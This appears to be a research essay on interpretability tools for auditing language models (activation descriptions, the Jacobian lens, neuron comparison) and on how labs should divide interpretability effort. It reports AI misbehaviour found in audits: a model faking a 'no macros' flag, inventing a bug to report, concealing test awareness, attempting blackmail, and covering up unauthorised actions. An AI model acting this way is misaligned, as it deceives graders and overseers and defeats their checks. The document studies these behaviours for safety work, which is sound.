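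If each run has a 12% chance of finding the answer, 20 independent runs have a 92% chance of finding it at least once. But about 17 or 18 of the 20 reports would miss it, and someone would have to work out which were right.

Two details make the result a weaker guide to other audits. First, the verbaliser started as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fabricated documents, and its descriptions may draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This does not matter much if the auditor only wants a lead, but it weakens the descriptions as evidence of what the model was computing. Second, the result depended on the choice of layer. The researchers used one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had located a relevant feature. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the motive behind them, and an auditor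 of a new model would not know which layer to choose.

### Suspicions that a model does not voice

Descriptions of activations can also show when a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, it was aware in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never wrote that it suspected a test. It was aware in 16% of responses on a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. The 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified given at the start also comes from this work.

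Nobody can check these figures against the model's actual beliefs, so the researchers tested whether the figures moved in the expected direction. The figures rose when the researchers added a vector representing being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. Rewriting test prompts to look more like real requests lowered the figures or left them unchanged.

But the measure is not a probability. It counts a response if the description of any one of 50 tokens refers to a test, so a false reference in one description per thousand would flag about 5% of responses. It can also miss many cases. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

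The descriptions are often wrong about details. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the passage did not mention. The descriptions were right more often about the general theme than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some things into words, possibly including a backdoor's trigger.

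The amount of text the method generates also limits its coverage. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million. The researchers consider the method impractical for longer transcripts, and agents often produce much longer ones.

### A shared workspace

The Jacobian lens is a much cheaper tool. It works like the logit lens but first multiplies the activation by a matrix:

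J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ).

This matrix describes how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ changes the final vector, both at that token and at later ones. It is averaged over 1,000 prompts, so it captures an activation's general tendency to make the model produce certain words, immediately or later. The output is a ranked list of single words.

According to *Verbalizable Representations*, the directions behind these words form a workspace that many of the model's circuits share. If so, an auditor could read many of the model's intermediate conclusions in one place without tracing the circuits that produced or used them. The workspace would also be something like the bottleneck that deception probes have failed to find, at least for behaviour that the model has to reason about.

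The lens worked well on the model from the auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked among the top 25 at the start of its responses, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" They never did in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the logit lens found neither word.

A second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began to answer ordinary coding requests but not other requests, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed them. The words also appeared earlier in training, when the model had read documents about cheating but had not yet practised it, so they may partly reflect those documents.

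The most useful result for an audit concerns test awareness. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a simulated scenario, and said it was being tested in 71% of them. After the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations, it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In most of the altered runs, it still refused on ethical grounds. From the original runs alone, an auditor would have concluded with 95% confidence that the blackmail rate was at most about 1.7%. Removing the directions may have affected the model in other ways, so its rate in real use may not be 7%.

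Routine processing largely bypasses the workspace, and the study warns that misbehaviour might do the same if the model has practised it enough. A mechanism that led directly from a trigger to a harmful output would produce no intermediate result to appear in the workspace. An empty workspace is therefore weakest as evidence against the kind of flaw planted in the sleeper-agent experiment.

Some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the lens's average. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey present a version of the lens that groups similar activations, fits a matrix to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that models used in their reasoning.

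### Comparing neurons before and after training

Auditors may not need any of these trained tools if they can read individual neurons. Neurons are often considered hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

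*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applied this to audits, comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. The finetuned models had planted backdoors, had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

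Shone and Dunlap conclude that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This would make auditing easier, because an auditor could describe the original model's neurons once and then check which ones each finetuned version uses differently. The flaw would still not be obvious, since the neurons involved would have ordinary functions and only their new use would be suspicious.

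The same study gives an example of a false claim of absence. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, then test it with questions about that knowledge. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could fail every question and still contain the answers.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

All these success rates come from flaws that researchers planted, which may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a model on a narrow subject biases its activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of this bias. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* found that the changes to the weights are also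 concentrated. The dominant direction of the difference between the finetuned and original weights was enough to isolate the planted behaviour.

A natural flaw could develop gradually over months of training on many subjects, and there may be no clean version of the model for comparison. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes an earlier search in which OpenAI researchers used such a comparison to find the features behind misaligned behaviour. They had the model from before the problematic finetuning, and they knew which finetuning was the problem.

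Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and a model with an accidental flaw would not have had that training. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw, because nobody knows which kind is most like the flaws in future frontier models. Their average success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind to 22.2% on the hardest, which suggests that no single value of s would apply to a real audit.

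### What audits before release have found

Anthropic has used these tools on models it was about to release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages, a flaw that had not been deliberately planted. In one case, descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before it replied in Russian, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model seemed to be treating the user as a non-native English speaker. The descriptions led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples in the data.

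In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. When researchers applied the Jacobian lens to a similar case, the word "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned anything. The prompt had told the model that tool calls were private, so the word may not have been a sign of deception.

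Other findings involved deception. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a training task that forbade macros, then added a variable indicating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which its written output never mentioned. When Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when it made this decision, followed by "fake".

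In nearly all these cases, the odd behaviour was already visible in the transcript, and the internal tools helped explain it. Unspoken test awareness is the main exception. The tools have therefore been more useful for explaining odd behaviour than for finding it, which still depends on someone noticing the right transcript. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, describes a study in which pre-release audits caught models that openly sabotaged their work. Automated agents alone missed subtler sabotage, and people had to read the transcripts.

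These audits do not show how many flaws they missed. Auditors could estimate the number with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two teams audit the same model separately, and one finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which would put the total at 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if, as AuditBench suggests, some flaws are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. It would be more informative if one team worked from transcripts and the other from activations, because they would be less likely to miss the same flaws.

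## How to divide research effort while the question is open

Auditors can already use probes, lenses and descriptions of activations without a map of the whole model. No one yet knows whether models reuse enough of their parts to make such a map useful, but the people who run and fund interpretability teams still have to decide how to divide effort between building it and improving the existing tools.

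### What each option gains and loses

Researchers have roughly five options. They can try to fully reverse-engineer a network, so that they can explain completely how it computes its outputs. They can do applied work, starting from a present safety problem and using whatever knowledge of the model's internals helps to solve it. They can also train new models whose workings are easier to understand, or build AI systems to interpret models. Finally, they can work on safety measures that need no interpretability, such as limits on access and monitors that check only a model's output.

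| Option | If models reuse their parts widely | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Full reverse-engineering | A parts list could support claims about untested behaviour | A growing pile of separate circuits, each informative about one task |
| Applied work | A tool built for one problem is more likely to work on the next | Each tool still works on its own problem, but researchers must rebuild and retest it for others |
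| Training readable models | The parts are easier to find | Training might produce shared parts that ordinary models lack |
| Automated interpretability | Many agents can check each part | Agents can study more mechanisms than people can, but rare ones still escape |
| Safety work without interpretability | Mostly unaffected | Mostly unaffected, and more depends on it |

Of the research options, only full reverse-engineering loses most of its value if a model's parts are not reusable. Training readable models is the only option that might change whether those parts are reusable.

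### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Under the new approach described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods such as prompting and probes first, and develops new ones only when those fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a proxy task that could confirm their findings.

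Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector for test awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk the day after the post appeared, Nanda said the field's long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem.

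The team also drew on its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It first tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features, but nobody could say what a given reconstruction error meant for the method's usefulness. The researchers learned more once they tested specific predictions. They had expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, and it generally did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget things. They were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, for example that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person.

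Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles to a complete account. Models store features in superposition, sometimes spread over several layers. Autoencoders leave large errors that show no sign of going away. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, as the backup heads did in the indirect-object circuit, so these experiments give unclear results. Modern models also sample long chains of text and call outside tools, which makes the computation much more complicated.

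The post describes reverse-engineering as "one bet among several" and does not call for ending it. But the team thinks the next researcher to join the field will probably do more good on safety-relevant proxy tasks than on reverse-engineering. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports a blunter verdict, that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

Some readers thought this way of choosing projects would prevent discoveries. One commenter on the post imagined Newton or Darwin having to predict a theory's practical effects before inventing it, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects instead that interpretability methods have disadvantages that black-box methods avoid. If both are judged by the same performance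 test, the research that survives is whatever beat the baseline, which may not be what produced the most understanding.

That objection applies to research on compositionality. An experiment on whether parts recur across tasks would not improve any monitor in the short term, so a team that judged everything by present performance might never run it. Under DeepMind's looser rules, any falsifiable prediction can serve as a proxy task if the underlying question matters for safety. Predicting a model's answers to new combinations of known parts would qualify.

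### Anthropic's shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the work on circuits, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

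The team wants better monitors that read activations, partly because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the thinking happens inside the model, monitors that read text will miss more of it.

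Another reason to work on explaining single events is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted and what in the situation influenced it. They only need to explain that one event, which they can do without knowing how the model does everything else.

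The team is continuing some basic research on model cognition and on how models generalise from their training. Lindsey also mentions new work that describes cognition at different levels of abstraction, so the change is partly a move away from starting with the smallest parts. It is still a large change for a company whose chief executive, Amodei, earlier wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI before models became overwhelmingly powerful.

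Compositionality also matters more when a model doesn't verbalise its reasoning. If a model that used to write down its steps still computes them internally, a tool such as the Jacobian lens might recover some of them. If it has instead learned a direct mechanism that skips those steps, better white-box monitors would help much less. Anthropic's applied programme therefore also depends on compositional mechanisms, but only in the reasoning it monitors, and the same parts don't have to recur everywhere.

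### The case for complete understanding

The best-known reply to DeepMind came from Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that the field has made plenty of progress towards circuits that are both simpler and more faithful. Gao's first reason for wanting full understanding is that it makes it much easier to find out what is actually going on. Gao emphasises debugging, where a team with only a list of symptoms can easily settle on the wrong cause.

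Gao cites OpenAI's November 2025 work on sparse circuits as an example of progress. Gao and colleagues trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this was small enough for a person to read in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text. Across the test tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with similar prediction error.

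Sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, so the sparse equivalent of a $100 million training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also had preliminary results from linking a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, which would avoid replacing the ordinary model. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become cheap enough for frontier use.

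Even a perfectly readable sparse model might have a separate circuit for each task. To show that sparse training helps with the enumeration problem, researchers would have to find that the model uses the same small circuits in many tasks.

The ambitious case gained support in October 2026 from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. Its author, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, revisited InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Superposition had been the wrong explanation for this model's seemingly unreadable neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable in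 models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, better architectures may provide some of the readability that OpenAI achieved with sparse weights, without requiring the weights to be sparse.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later reported that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. The main test of sparsity used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few specialised sub-networks called experts. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

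*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether this holds as models grow. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. The share fell with size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many. An auditor explaining a single token would therefore have more neurons to examine in the larger model.

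These counts do not show whether neurons do the same job in different tasks. Shone and Dunlap came closer to showing this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. They found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This would let researchers compare neurons throughout a model, and so look for shared parts, without first training an autoencoder for each layer. Businesses are interested too. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

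### Approaches outside the two camps

The choice between pragmatic and ambitious work leaves out several kinds of research. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues compare six research orientations by their goals, assumptions and trade-offs.

| Orientation | Aim | Why reuse matters to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Solve safety problems, measured on proxy tasks | It decides how far each tool carries over |
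| Ambitious | Complete mechanistic understanding | The whole effort depends on it |
| Developmental | Describe how models learn | Training snapshots could show whether new skills build on old parts |
| Across time | Find the causes of a model's behaviour | One cause could affect many behaviours |
| Introspective | Have models interpret themselves | A model trained to explain some tasks may explain others |
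| Automated | Scale up discovery with software | It decides how much there is to discover |

The aims in the table come from the survey, and the right-hand column shows how the question of reuse applies to each. Developmental work is unusual because it could both help answer that question and benefit from the answer. Barez and colleagues treat weight-sparse training as one of several methods for building readable models, not as a separate orientation. They also list the diversion of researchers from other work as a risk of interpretability.

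Some plans seek the benefits of complete understanding without requiring a person to read every part of the model. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to both Nanda and Gao, arguing that each makes an important point but misses something. It presents predictive concept decoders, in which one network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts and another uses the list to answer questions about the model. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from Oxford, similarly suggests that people such as doctors might question and correct models in ordinary language if neurons and autoencoder features prove hard to use.

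*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a larger version of this idea. The research organisation Transluce would train an "oversight model" on a large collection of experiments on another model, then reward it for solving oversight tasks with verifiable answers, and finally teach it to answer questions such as whether the other model has a hidden objective. Automation would make the experiments less work to run, but the oversight model would still have to answer questions about behaviour that none of them covered. It could do so reliably only if that behaviour had something in common with the behaviour in the experiments.

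The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, wants to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the algorithm that a model has learned. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hoped-for process:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as the model acquires it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a program that estimates the model's behaviour without running it on samples.
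3. Give the program a description of the inputs and estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

The estimate would appeal to an auditor mainly because it would not require an observed catastrophe. People would not need to understand the structure either, as long as a program could use it. If a model had a separate mechanism for every task, the advice would probably have to be very long, but software can handle a long list better than a person can. The group does not have this process working yet, and Winer lists the estimators among the ingredients it still needs.

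### Urgency and usefulness are not evidence about reuse

Two leading teams have moved away from mapping whole models, but the reasons they give mostly don't concern whether models consist of many unrelated mechanisms.

| Reason for the change | Team | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| A simple vector exposed misbehaviour that tests had missed | DeepMind | Usefulness of partial understanding |
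| Autoencoders leave persistent errors | DeepMind | Quality of current tools |
| Networks compensate for disabled parts | DeepMind | Difficulty of experiments |
| Advanced AI may arrive in 2 to 5 years | DeepMind | Urgency |
| Models reason more without writing it down | Anthropic | Urgency, and need for white-box tools |
| Incidents need investigation | Anthropic | Present demand |
| Probes on sparse features did not generalise better | DeepMind | Reuse, indirectly |

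Only the failed prediction about probes has much to do with reuse. If a feature does the same job everywhere, a probe that relies on it should keep working on unfamiliar data. But the probe could also fail because the autoencoder found the wrong features, so the model may still have many shared parts that the autoencoder missed.

Where to put researchers depends on timing as well as on whether models reuse parts. A team might be certain that a frontier model consists of a few thousand shared parts and still choose applied work, because it expected to need fifteen years to list those parts and expected the danger to arrive in five. DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five.

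The optimists can make the same mistake in reverse, by treating small circuits and readable neurons as evidence of reuse.

### Working out the bet

Suppose a full programme of ambitious work reduces risk by 10 units if parts are reusable and by nothing if they are not, while applied work reduces it by 3 units either way. Let p be the probability that parts are reusable.

| Programme | Parts reusable | Parts not reusable | Expected value |
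|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Applied | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two have equal expected value when 10p = 3, so ambitious work has the higher expected value when p is above 0.3. The numbers are invented, and changing them moves this break-even point. For example, if safety work without interpretability reduced risk by 4 units either way, it would beat applied interpretability, and ambitious work would need p above 0.4 to beat it.

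Time enters as a second probability. Let q be the chance that ambitious work finishes early enough to matter, given that parts are reusable. Its expected value is then 10pq, and it breaks even when

p = 0.3 / q.

If q is 0.5, p must be at least 0.6. If q is below 0.3, no value of p is high enough. A team that comes to expect advanced AI sooner may therefore lower its estimate of q and abandon the ambitious programme without changing its view of how models work. An observer who sees only the decision learns about pq, not about p itself. Cheaper automation could raise q again.

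Parts may also be reusable in only some kinds of task. Ambitious work would then support claims of limited scope. Suppose it is worth 4 units in that case and 10 if parts are reusable throughout. With a 10% chance of full reuse and a 50% chance of partial reuse, the expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so ambitious work would break even although full reuse is unlikely.

The calculation so far favours putting everything into one programme, but returns usually diminish, since the first researchers take the most promising projects. Suppose that each programme's payoff grows with the square root of its share of the effort, so half the effort earns about 71% of the payoff. If ambitious work gets a share x, the total is

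10p√x + 3√(1 − x),

which is highest when x = (10p)² / ((10p)² + 9).

| Probability of reuse, p | Everything on ambitious work | Everything on applied work | Best share for ambitious work | Value of the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 10% | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 74% | 5.8 |

At break-even, an equal split beats either extreme by about 40%. Even someone who thinks reuse unlikely should want a small ambitious programme, and someone who thinks it fairly likely should still fund applied work. What the next researcher should work on therefore depends on what others are already doing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on pragmatic interpretability, while Wiblin put the whole field of mechanistic interpretability in the hundreds. These counts are rough and may define the field differently, but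 they suggest that applied work was then the smaller part, which would have strengthened DeepMind's argument. Now that DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved towards applied work, it may be the larger part.

An experiment on reuse has value only if its result could change the allocation. In the earlier version without diminishing returns, a planner who first learned whether parts are reusable would get 10 with probability p and 3 otherwise. At p = 0.3 that averages 5.1, which is 2.1 more than choosing without knowing. Real experiments are sometimes wrong, so the table below adds two imperfect ones. The "even-handed" experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not parts are reusable. The "strict" one succeeds 50% of the time if parts are reusable and 5% of the time if they are not.

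| Probability of reuse, p | Value of certainty | Even-handed experiment | Strict experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

All three are worth most at break-even in this table. An effort that is already split has less to gain, because the split is a hedge. With diminishing returns and an equal division at p = 0.3, certainty is worth about 1.0 instead of 2.1. That is still a third of what the entire applied programme would deliver, and a small team might complete an experiment like this in months.

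The prediction test described earlier, in which one team lists a model's parts and another chooses new combinations of them, resembles the strict experiment. A team would be unlikely to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, by luck. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might reuse parts that the team had not identified correctly. The test could therefore persuade a sceptic to fund more ambitious work, but it would rarely persuade an optimist to stop. To persuade an optimist, researchers would need to measure how often their methods miss shared parts in a model known to have them, perhaps because they had trained it that way.
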